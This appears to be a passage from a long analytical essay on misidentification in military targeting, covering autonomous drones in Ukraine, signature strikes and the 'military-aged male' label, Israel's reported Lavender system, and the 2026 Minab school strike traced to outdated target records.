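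Neither the ICRC nor Additional Protocol I gives a percentage. An attack in which two thirds of the flags are wrong surely fails the ICRC's test. The second row is harder to judge because 98% sounds reliable, yet the software still flags 100 civilian vehicles. The test seems to rule out that attack too if the users could foresee those matches. Pilots and artillery observers also misidentify vehicles, and the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, which is less than perfection. This is a fair objection, but it only helps an army that has measured how often its people make the same mistake on the same road.

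Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, another Romanian account of the New York Times investigation, reports that some experts go further and argue that states should one day require AI in weapons, because nothing checks what an unguided bomb or shell will hit. This is plausible for a weapon whose target a person has already found, since software could cancel the attack if the object looks wrong. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches for its own target, because a false positive can send a drone into a vehicle many kilometres from the nearest soldier, while a badly aimed shell endangers whatever is near the target.

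### Changed conditions, decoys and proxies

The table uses the same detection and false-positive rates everywhere, but these rates change with the conditions. The ICRC lists the time of day, the weather and enemy countermeasures among the things that may affect a weapon's sensors and algorithms, and says users must understand these effects before they attack. If developers filmed their carriers in summer, snow on the roof or a low winter sun may change the scores. The metal cages that crews weld onto vehicles as protection against drones may also change them. The errors also tend to repeat. If the software mistakes one model of delivery van for a carrier, it will probably do so every time it films that model from the same angle, so ten drones with the same software don't provide ten independent checks.

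Enemy forces will also try to cause errors. They can put up an inflatable tank to attract a drone, or cover a real tank to hide its outline. An attack on a decoy wastes a drone, and it may kill a family if the decoy is beside their farmhouse. Simple signatures are vulnerable too, because a cheap transmitter can imitate a radar. Software faces such deception in tests only if the testers arrange it. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because enemies try to deceive them.

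Other errors come from proxies, features that happened to accompany the target in the training pictures. Suppose most of the company's carriers were on muddy tracks and most of its civilian trucks were on asphalt. A classifier could learn to detect the mud and still pass any test that used pictures from the same collection. But it would flag tractors on muddy tracks and miss carriers on the motorway. Developers can look for such errors by testing the classifier on carriers on asphalt and tractors in mud, but they have to suspect the proxy first.

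Public results from Ukraine in 2025 and 2026 mostly cover successful strikes, so they are of limited use for estimating what share of the software's matches are correct. A success in the September 2026 trials shows that the software can find a moving military vehicle, but does not show how often it would choose a bus instead. The hit rates that soldiers and manufacturers have given for AI guidance have the same limitation. To estimate the share, testers would have to fly the drones over ordinary traffic and count the wrong matches.

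One remedy is to narrow the profile. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* argues that limiting the types of targets a weapon can engage may reduce the number of similar-looking civilian vehicles that fall within its profile. But a narrower profile misses more real targets, which gives armies a reason to widen it again.

Another proposal is to add profiles of things that the weapon must not hit. The software would attack a vehicle unless it also detected, for example, a red cross. Moyes objects that this reverses the legal presumption of civilian status. Civilians would have to carry a sign that the software recognises, and most civilian cars have none. He also worries about the protective emblems if it becomes known that they stop certain weapons, presumably because soldiers would start to paint them on their own trucks. The objection is strong against relying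 on such a profile to protect civilians in general, but weaker against adding one to a weapon that an army is going to use anyway, because the profile could still stop it from hitting an ambulance.

### Profiles of objects and profiles of people

"Tank" works fairly well as an image class because a tank's appearance is closely tied to its function and almost nobody outside an army drives one. A moving tank also usually remains a lawful target for the next hour. "Combatant", by contrast, is a legal status with no corresponding shape. Developers can train software to detect a person, a helmet or a long object in someone's hands, but a medic may wear the helmet and a farmer may carry the long object. A soldier who has just surrendered still looks much like one who is fighting. Article 36 expects any visible marker of combatant status to carry severe risks of false positives, because that status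 can change.

Weapons with anti-personnel profiles, which are meant to match people, raise a different recognition problem from weapons with anti-materiel profiles, which are meant to match objects. Better cameras and more training pictures should reduce confusion between tanks and tractors. They would also help software detect people, but that is already easy compared with establishing what someone is doing and why, which often can't be determined from any picture.

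The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes remotely controlled machine guns from the Ukrainian company DevDroid that automatically detect and track people. The company leaves automatic firing switched off because it fears that the guns would shoot friendly troops. It says it could enable the feature but first needs more experience and feedback from ground forces. DevDroid has commercial reasons to praise its product, so its caution is fairly good evidence that the guns can't yet reliably tell friendly troops from enemy troops. That distinction should be easier to make than recognising surrender, because an army can mark its own soldiers.

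An army could try to avoid the problem by using such weapons only where every person is an enemy fighter, for instance against a trench that civilians left long ago. Then the commander distinguishes fighters from civilians by choosing the place, and the software only has to find people. Moyes thinks existing law might permit this if the army effectively kept civilians out for as long as the weapon was active. But this would not protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC adds that weapons unable to spare such soldiers may violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors, depending on how an army uses the weapons. It considers this most likely with swarms, which could strike large numbers of soldiers who were already out of the fight.

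The difference between profiling people and profiling objects is limited. A strike on a tank usually kills the crew, and an anti-materiel profile, like one for people, doesn't include a crew member's raised hands. Moyes accepts that arguing against profiling people is different from arguing against weapons that harm people. Still, someone who climbs out of a tank and runs is no longer part of the target, whereas they would match a profile for "person" wherever they went. This helps explain why Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) and the ICRC both call on states to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

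Confirmed combat use of such a profile is hard to find. According to Small Wars Journal, the alleged "Terminator mode" test near Chasiv Yar would, if confirmed, be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat. It is unclear whether those drones selected any targets themselves.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. They were Molniyas, small fixed-wing aircraft that Russia produces in large numbers. Operators had sent one towards a gas station 14 kilometres from the front line. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the station. It exploded against the wall, close to people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries.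 Outlook India notes that the state news agency Ukrinform at first reported two deaths and nine people injured.

Ukrainian officials and drone specialists told The New York Times, for an investigation published on 24 August, that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside they found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that sells from $249 and can run image-recognition software. The module was unencrypted, so the specialists could examine the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code that they said showed what the developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

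As with the V2U, the missing antenna alone doesn't show that the drone chose its own target. According to Antena 3, investigators argued that a drone on a preprogrammed route wouldn't need an Nvidia computer. But this drone also navigated by comparing pictures of the terrain, and the computer could have been there only for that. The code is much stronger evidence, because a list of objects to attack has no use in navigation. However, only Ukrainian specialists have reportedly read it.

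Outsiders have seen physical evidence only from other drones. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar aircraft, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was a Jetson Orin. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. The link between that drone and the others rests on Ukrainian officials' findings and on shared features such as radio silence and launch in waves. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting, though Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* presents her judgement as conditional on the findings being confirmed. The drone probably carried target-recognition software, but the public can't check this independently.

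Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality" to follow certain objects. If he is right, its performance over a real city depended on how closely the simulated scenes resembled one. According to Ukrainian experts, Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas in the area since May, so the strike may have been part of a test.

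Accounts differ considerably on what the operators had chosen. Hindustan Times writes that they sent the drone to an area without designating a target and left it to find a match. Antena 3 reports that they programmed it to head for a particular gas station, where it chose the exact target itself. Digi24 writes that they programmed it to hit that station and that the AI chose only the point of impact. McAuliffe, in Salon, calls it a "less comprehensive form" of autonomous targeting, because people selected the station as the target area and the software picked the final aim point. Semafor goes further in the title of its article, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

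Most of these accounts retell the same investigation, so they can't confirm or refute one another. Knowing the limits of the drone's search area would help show whether the gas station was the target or only the place to look for one. If the drone would have dived at a propane tank in a garden two streets before the station, the software selected the target from a category. If the program allowed it to attack only within the station, the operators had already selected the target in the ordinary sense, and the software chose which part to hit. None of the accounts describes such a limit.

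McAuliffe's description fits the present evidence best, because the more detailed accounts agree that the operators chose one particular station. On Sari's broad reading of "select", people did part of the selecting either way, because they also chose propane tanks as a class. The strike still differs from last-mile autonomy, because no operator marked the object on a screen. Nobody could look through the drone's camera during the approach, notice the people near the building and turn the drone away.

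A classification error doesn't appear to have caused the three deaths. The drone hit a wall on its way to the station, and the software may have recognised propane tanks correctly. Local air-defence officials told the New York Times that Russia's tests in the city had also targeted fuel pumps and military recruitment centres, and it is unclear why Russia chose these. A recruitment centre may be a military objective, but propane tanks at a gas station are normally civilian objects, and nothing in the accounts suggests that this station was supplying troops. If it wasn't, the attack was unlawful however accurate the classifier was, because the people who planned it had chosen a civilian target.

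## Categories applied to people

Software can recognise a propane tank by its shape, but a member of an insurgent group is harder to identify because he usually wears the same clothes as his neighbours, drives the same kind of pick-up and may carry the same rifle. In Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and Gaza, armed forces and intelligence agencies have therefore classified people by indirect evidence, such as phone use, travel, companions, age and sex. People still decided whether to fire in these campaigns, so most of the errors came from the categories and how people applied them, not from autonomy in the weapons.

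### Named targets and signature strikes

In a personality strike, the attackers know who the target is, or think they do. In a signature strike, they attack people whose names they don't know, because of behavior that supposedly marks them as fighters. According to an opinion in *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States*, a lawsuit over a strike in Yemen, the usual evidence is where people live, whom they associate with and whether they behave as militants commonly do. Even after such a strike, the government may not know whom it has killed.

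In an abstract published in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller writes that signature strikes made up the vast majority of US drone attacks. He cites a 2010 Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were leaders. This figure gives his claim some support, but it measures the rank of those killed, and the attackers may have known the names of some foot soldiers.

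According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, no administration official had defended signature strikes on the record in the more than four years since the tactic became known. Officials instead described strikes on specific, senior members of al-Qaeda. President Obama signalled in May 2013 that he would phase out signature strikes, and President Trump reportedly brought them back within months of taking office.

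Public knowledge of the signatures comes mainly from anonymous officials. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected several for Pakistan, including training camps and convoys that resemble those of fleeing Taliban or al-Qaeda leaders. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* repeats an official's joke to the New York Times that when the CIA sees three men doing jumping jacks, it suspects a terrorist training camp. A training camp may well be a lawful target, so the joke is about how little evidence the agency needed to decide that it had found one.

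### Phones, patterns of life and the target list

Pattern-of-life analysis means watching a person, house, vehicle or phone for long enough to learn its routine. Analysts record where a man sleeps, which roads he uses, whom he meets and when he switches off his phone. If they already know who he is, the routine helps them predict where he will be at a given time, and they can check the prediction. They may also infer from an unidentified man's routine that he is a fighter, which is much riskier because a smuggler, a doctor on call or a man avoiding the Taliban may keep the same hours.

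Much of the surveillance is of phones. The Intercept, which published leaked US military documents called the Drone Papers in 2015, reports that most drone strikes aim at a phone. One drone operator said in an interview quoted by E-International Relations, "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones". A drone can carry a simulated cell tower, code-named GILGAMESH, which makes the target's phone connect to it. Operators then use the signals to locate the phone. They call a strike that neutralises the phone a "touchdown" and one that kills the intended person a "jackpot". A strike can be a touchdown but not a jackpot if, for example, the target has lent the phone to his brother. So even a strike on a named person relies on an inference about who is holding the phone.

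*Drones as Techno-legal Assemblages* (Smith, 2022) describes a "disposition matrix" that combined the targets of several US security agencies, with a file on each person. Computer analysis helped to determine the most important targets, and a committee headed by the president decided whom to kill. Leaked documents also describe "baseball cards", which summarise a person's data, relationships and pattern of life. Senior officials who approve a strike based on such a card depend on whoever compiled it. In Yemen, where the United States had few human sources, much of the intelligence came from intercepted signals, often from foreign governments with their own agendas.

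The US National Security Agency's SKYNET program shows how software could produce candidates for such a list. It searched Pakistani phone data for habits that the agency associated with couriers, such as suspicious travel, changing handsets frequently and often switching phones off. The highest score went to Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Pakistan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden and regularly met militants for work. The software correctly identified his contacts and travel, and more data of the same kind would only have raised his score, because a good reporter covering militants has to travel much as a courier does.

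The data scientist Patrick Ball, who reviewed the leaked slides, objected that the agency had very few known terrorists to train and test the model on. If it tested the model on the same profiles it had used for training, the results would look far too good. He also calculated that a false-positive rate of 0.008%, which would be excellent in business, would wrongly flag about 15,000 people across Pakistan's population. It is not publicly known whether the United States killed anyone because of a SKYNET score, although the former CIA director Michael Hayden said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata."

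The risk of inferring guilt from contacts also arises without such software. In August 2012, three young men came to the Yemeni village of Khashamir and asked to see Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had just preached against al-Qaeda. He feared that they belonged to the group, so he took his relative Waleed, a policeman, and met them in the open outside the mosque. A US drone killed all five. E-International Relations describes this as a probable signature strike, but the US government has never explained it to the family. If the three visitors were militants, anyone watching from above would have correctly seen two local men meeting militants, but could not have seen that the imam was there because he opposed them.

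### "Military-aged male" and the count of the dead

A "military-aged male", or MAM in radio traffic, is a man or boy who looks old enough to fight. The term can simply describe who is present, since a commander who hears "five MAMs" learns that the observer sees no women or small children. But Holder (2021) writes in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that international humanitarian law has no such category and that the US rules of engagement in Afghanistan had none either. He writes that US forces nevertheless treated MAMs as combatants unless someone proved otherwise. This reverses the legal presumption of civilian status.

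Officials reportedly applied the same presumption when they counted the dead. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as "simple logic", given who was likely to be in areas of known militant activity.

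Suppose strikes kill 100 men in a remote valley, 40 of whom had nothing to do with the insurgency. No troops visit the valley, and intelligence clears only one in twenty of the innocent men. The government counts every man not cleared as a combatant, so it records 98 combatants and two civilians, an error rate of 2% instead of 40%. If the attackers become less careful and 80 of the next 100 dead are innocent, the recorded rate rises only to 4%. Officials who rely on these records see no reason to change the targeting rule, because they use the same assumption to choose the targets and to check the results.

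The counting rule may help explain why the official totals were so low. The Obama administration estimated in 2016 that almost eight years of strikes had killed between 64 and 117 non-combatants, while independent estimates ranged from 207 to 801. We don't know how much of the gap comes from the rule, because the government did not release the dates or places of the deaths. Independent counts can err in the opposite direction. Holder notes that monitors of explosive weapons assume victims are civilians unless media reports identify them as armed or security actors. An honest count would include a third category for people whose status nobody has established.

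The Drone Papers contain the best-known figures on this problem. Over five months in north-eastern Afghanistan, US strikes killed 155 people, of whom 19 were the intended targets, or "jackpots". The military labelled at least 136 others "enemy killed in action". The documents also give a success rate of 70%, calculated by dividing jackpots by operations, which implies about 27 operations. This rate does not account for how many other people each strike killed.

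Almost nine in ten of the dead were not the people the military meant to kill, but they weren't necessarily civilians. Some were probably fighters travelling with the target. The label doesn't show how many, since an intelligence source told The Intercept that officials applied it to any dead man unless evidence cleared him. The figures also cover only one region and a short period, and they include strikes by aircraft other than drones. Because operators were targeting particular people, the figures aren't evidence about the accuracy of signature strikes. They do show that knowing the target's name does little to protect the people around him.

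### The Uruzgan strike

Records released under freedom of information requests document one case almost minute by minute. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team and Afghan troops landed near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them. An AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles driving towards the village, and a Predator drone followed them for more than three hours. The drone's crew was in Nevada, and image analysts, called screeners, watched the video in Florida. At about 8:46, two crewed helicopters destroyed all three vehicles.

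The passengers were unarmed Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban have persecuted, and were travelling at night and in a group for safety. EMCA Wiki's summary of Holder's 2025 book puts the death toll at 15 or more civilians, while U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives up to 23.

The ground team's air controller, who coordinated aircraft for the commander, had made up his mind before the Predator arrived. At 4:55, he told the gunship crew that the vehicles were "bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough to engage. The Predator crew then searched for weapons. When they saw no weapon, only a cold spot on the passengers' chests, the pilot counted this against the passengers too, saying that Afghans wrapped their weapons in their clothes so that nobody could identify them.

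The geographer Derek Gregory traces the crew's changing vocabulary in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. At first the crew spoke of "individuals", "passengers" and "guys". At 5:34, after a possible sighting of a rifle, they switched to "MAMs" (military-aged males). Two minutes later the screeners reported at least one child near an SUV. The sensor operator swore and asked where, and the pilot complained that the screeners should have said "possible child". He then told the controller there were "two possible children". The screeners' messages, as an intelligence sergeant later read them to investigators, did not include the word "possible".

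At 7:38 the pilot reported 21 MAMs, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed they were about twelve, the pilot changed this to "early teens", and the screeners agreed and later reduced the number to one adolescent. The controller replied that "12-13 years old with a weapon is just as dangerous". Holder points out that the words people agreed to use had changed in those two minutes, although what was on the screen had not.

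Other descriptions changed in the same direction. A scuffle was later described as the potential use of human shields, and the crew took the passengers' dawn prayer as a sign that they were Taliban. When the vehicles turned away from the village, the crew and the controller discussed whether they were "flanking" the American position. The screeners wrote that the vehicles were too far away to be doing so, but the crew never told the controller.

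A military lawyer in Kandahar, Captain Brad Cowan, looked at much the same evidence and advised against an airstrike because the vehicles were moving away and rifles proved nothing in a country where "everybody has a weapon". He also reasoned that if the screeners could recognise a child in such poor video, the child had to be quite young. Officers in Kandahar decided to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles, but the ground commander did not know this and ordered the attack.

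Two generals investigated, Timothy McHale of the army and Robert Otto of the air force. McHale found four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground commander's decision and ill-defined terminology. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), he concluded that the crew had led the commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. Otto wrote that the crew's faulty communications had allowed adolescents "to be transformed into military aged males" (Type Investigations, 2013), but he thought McHale had exaggerated the crew's role. McHale also wanted to ban the term "MAM" because it "implies that all adult males are combatants". Senior special forces officers objected. The US commander in Afghanistan, Stanley McChrystal, agreed with McHale, but soldiers kept using the term.

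Scholars disagree about how much of the strike the crew's words explain. Gregory describes an interpretation that grew stronger as each ambiguous sight confirmed the last. In *The Compliance Trap*, Holder emphasises incentives. He thinks the crew did not knowingly misdescribe children, but never seriously asked who the passengers were because they were looking for whatever would make a desired strike permissible. Holder's earlier article, *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, warns against explaining the strike from the crew's transcript alone. The transcript contains everything the crew said and heard, but only a fraction of what the controller and the commander heard. The crew did not decide to attack, and the decision seems to have surprised them.

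The timing supports Holder's caution. The controller called the vehicles bad 39 minutes before the crew began to say "MAM", so the label can't have created the suspicion, which came mainly from the intercepted messages. The crew also didn't hide the children completely, since the controller heard twice that there might be two. The vocabulary did help the suspicion persist after a report that should have weakened it. A ban on the term might have helped a little, but the controller told investigators he thought a military-age male could be as young as 13, and he could have acted on this view without the term.

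According to Type Investigations, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan claimed that it had never targeted and killed a military-age male who later turned out not to be an insurgent. That claim is hard to reconcile with Uruzgan, where the military's own investigators found that the passengers were civilians.

### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used software to nominate targets in Gaza on a much larger scale. It says Habsora, or The Gospel in English, helps it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Critics consider the claimed benefit for civilians unproven. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces struck more than 22,000 targets in roughly the first two months of the war, but not how many of them the system proposed. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands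 in Gaza* reports that a former intelligence officer called The Gospel "a mass assassination factory" and that the system identifies buildings and facilities.

A second system, Lavender, reportedly marked people. Abraham (2024) described it in *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it scored nearly every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people, a figure repeated in a Democracy Now! interview with Abraham.

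The officers said that early in the war the army approved the use of these lists without requiring staff to check why the machine had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the passage quoted by the politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the army knew the system made "errors" in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

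At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, the work would take 18,500 hours. With a 10% error rate, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The check described would remove only the women among them. It used sex as a sign of fighter status, as the category "military-aged male" does, but ignored age.

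The true error rate could be higher or lower than 10%. The figure is too low if the army counted a man who sometimes ran errands for a Hamas member as a correct match. If staff corrected some mistakes before a strike, fewer than 10% of the people attacked were wrongly marked.

Another program, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a man marked as a target went home, often to his family. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks officers were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. If the man was misidentified as a fighter, the strike kills his family and neighbours for no military advantage, even if the officer correctly applied the limit on civilian deaths.

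The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and says analysts must examine each target independently. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny Lavender exists.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. A database that combines phone records, contacts and addresses can also rank people, and a list that the rules treat as a starting point can become a list of targets if officers are in a hurry. The dispute is therefore mostly about what officers did with the output. The consistent testimony of six insiders is serious evidence, but they are anonymous, and most international coverage repeats what they said. Outsiders would need the system's logs to settle the question, because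 the logs would show how long each officer looked at a name and how often anyone rejected one.

### Which signatures could be lawful evidence

Defenders of these practices start from a real difficulty, which Gholiagha (2015) describes in *Individualized and Yet Dehumanized*. Combatants are fairly easy to tell from civilians when two regular armies fight, but hard to tell apart when one side wears no uniform. If armies could attack only people in uniform, insurgents could become immune from attack by not wearing one. Soldiers under sniper fire are also not expected to learn the sniper's name before shooting back. The legal test is whether a person belongs to a fighting force or is taking a direct part in hostilities, and conduct is often the best evidence of both.

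A signature strike isn't unlawful merely because the attackers don't know the target's name. According to UCLA's report of a talk by Heller, its legality depends on whether the behaviour they believe they saw would make someone a lawful target, and whether they have enough evidence that it happened. This assumes an armed conflict, which many lawyers dispute for Pakistan and Yemen. Without one, the much stricter rules of human rights law apply.

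Planting a roadside bomb or firing a mortar clearly passes the legal part of the test, though a drone crew must still distinguish a man burying a bomb from one repairing an irrigation ditch. Training in an armed group's camp can also pass, because it is good evidence that someone is joining the group's fighters. The doubt is whether the people observed are actually training at such a camp, as the joke about the jumping jacks suggests.

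In Heller's view, recruiting, producing propaganda, financing fighters and giving them food or lodging do not make a person a lawful target, because these activities sustain a war without being part of the fighting. Better surveillance can't change this. Even if analysts establish beyond doubt that a man let fighters sleep in his guesthouse, he is still a civilian.

Carrying a rifle is weak evidence that a man is a fighter where most civilians carry one too. The emptywheel blog quotes a letter in which Senator John McCain asked how the administration could avoid killing civilians in areas where "virtually all men, including civilians, carry weapons". Suppose 10% of the men in a valley are fighters, all of them carry rifles, and so do 95% of the other men. Seeing a man with a rifle then raises the probability that he is a fighter from 10% to about 10.5%. Travelling in a convoy, meeting militants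 and changing phones often are also weak evidence. They may be good reasons to keep watching someone, but none of them amounts to fighting, and neither does a person's age or sex.

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence only if each is much more common among fighters than among civilians and they don't all have the same innocent explanation. In Uruzgan, the observers saw men who travelled by night, kept together and turned away when jets flew over. Fear of the Taliban explains the first two signs, and fear of aircraft explains the third.

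The US government classified its signatures and its evidence, so outsiders can rarely judge a particular strike. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is easier to apply to the reported use of Lavender. A member of an armed wing can be a lawful target if his role is to fight, and Lavender's score may be a reasonable starting point for an inquiry. But if the raw intelligence was available and an officer spent only 20 seconds confirming that the target was male, he did not do everything feasible, whatever the system's error rate was.

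## How a wrong classification survives in a target database

The drone crew over Uruzgan used the label "military-aged male" for about three hours, but a building's label can stay in a target database for decades. The officers who rely on it may never have looked at the building.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. The school had had its own entrance for about ten years, but US planners worked from records that still classified it as an IRGC facility.

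### How a place becomes a target

Suppose an intelligence analyst finds a naval compound in a satellite image in 2010. She opens a record in the database of potential targets that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains for the US military. The record's "basic encyclopedia" number identifies the installation. She adds the coordinates, a code for the compound's function, such as naval headquarters, and the date of her review. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* explains that military agencies and commands are responsible for keeping the intelligence behind each number up to date.

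The compound is not yet a target. If planners want to attack it, specialists called targeteers put together a folder with pictures, the reasons for an attack and the exact points to hit. Other intelligence staff vet the folder by checking that its intelligence is accurate. The commander's staff then validate the target by checking that an attack would serve the operation and comply with the law. Only then should the compound go onto a strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, set standards for these steps and for removing targets from lists. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes their warning that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions".

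A mistake in the function code affects nearly every later step. A lawyer who reads "naval headquarters" will probably conclude that the compound is a military objective, and a weapons specialist will choose a missile that can destroy a headquarters. If the compound is actually a school, both can do their jobs properly and still help to destroy it. Accurate coordinates don't prevent this, because they only ensure that the missile hits the building in the record.

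The code may also start out right and become wrong later. If the navy fences off a corner of the compound and a school opens there, the record stays the same until someone notices the change, works out which record covers that corner, and either redraws the boundary or creates a new record for the school, which belongs on the no-strike list. Until then, anyone planning an attack on the compound can use the old record.

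Much of this upkeep was manual. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found the DIA's Modernized Integrated Database "unable to meet current needs". According to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, the old database was more than 30 years old, and its AI-supported successor, MARS, was due to be fully operational in early 2026. Replacing a database doesn't by itself correct its old records. Straight Arrow News, summarising a CNN investigation, reports that the outdated intelligence behind the Iran strikes came from both the old database and MARS.

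### The Minab school

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had been killed. Later counts are mostly lower. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, attributes the same two figures to Minab's prosecutor, so Amnesty's count may not be independent of his. Shalev also reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The true number is probably close to these later counts.

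Anyone who compared the record with recent pictures could have seen that it was wrong, and the school also had a website. Straight Arrow News reports that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. According to Antena 3 CNN's *Culisele atacului american*, dozens of people seemed to be playing in the yard in December 2025.

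One US analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Planners who opened the record in 2026 would not have seen these remarks.

The Pentagon's targeting platform displayed warnings on records that nobody had checked for years, and a senior officer had to approve such a site before it could join the strike list. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes despite the warnings, including the one that hit the school. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. If so, commanders must have seen the same warning many times, and it gave them no particular reason to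 worry about Minab, though the 2019 remarks would have.

Analysts had thousands of records to update before the war. They started with mobile targets and those that most threatened US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes some sense, because a mobile launcher can kill American troops and its record can be wrong within hours. But a fixed building will still be there the next day, so commanders could have left unchecked buildings off the first day's list and attacked them once someone had looked at a new picture.

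The Trump administration wanted a huge opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that this demand shortened the time for finalising targets. If a basic check of a record against a recent picture takes 20 minutes, which is a guess, checking 1,000 sites would take 333 hours of work, or about 11 hours for 30 analysts. Analysts can often learn little from a picture of a roof, but a recent picture of the Minab site would have shown them a playground.

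The Pentagon also had teams that looked for civilians near planned targets. They work with commanders on target planning and make sure that targets are military sites (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and the one at Central Command, which ran the attack, had gone from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning. The review wasn't mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the error, since a reviewer with access only to the main database would have seen the same label as everyone else.

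### What the software did

Central Command planned the strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images and other surveillance, and helps staff find, rank and assign targets. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it was among the system's recommended targets for the first day. Preparing proposed target lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

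The wrong label probably raised the site's priority as well as making it eligible. The IRGC's naval division was high on Central Command's list of priorities, so a building with that label would tend to rise in any ranking that followed the list. If so, the ranking worked as its users intended, and the error came from the record.

The New Indian Express points out that nothing reported so far shows that software chose the school by itself. Nor has anyone shown publicly that image-recognition software mistook the building for a base. People approved the target at several stages, and according to the same account, they remained highly confident in the military classification throughout. Several reviewers are little more likely than one to catch a wrong classification if they all rely on the same record.

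People made this kind of mistake long before Maven. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency had picked the wrong building while looking for a Yugoslav arms office, and that the databases for checking targets did not have the embassy's current location. China rejected the claim that the bombing was an accident. If Tenet's account is right, though, a bad record can lead a military to attack the wrong building even without AI. Maven may have made the error more likely at Minab by helping planners compile a list faster than people could check it, but outsiders can't test this without the system's logs.

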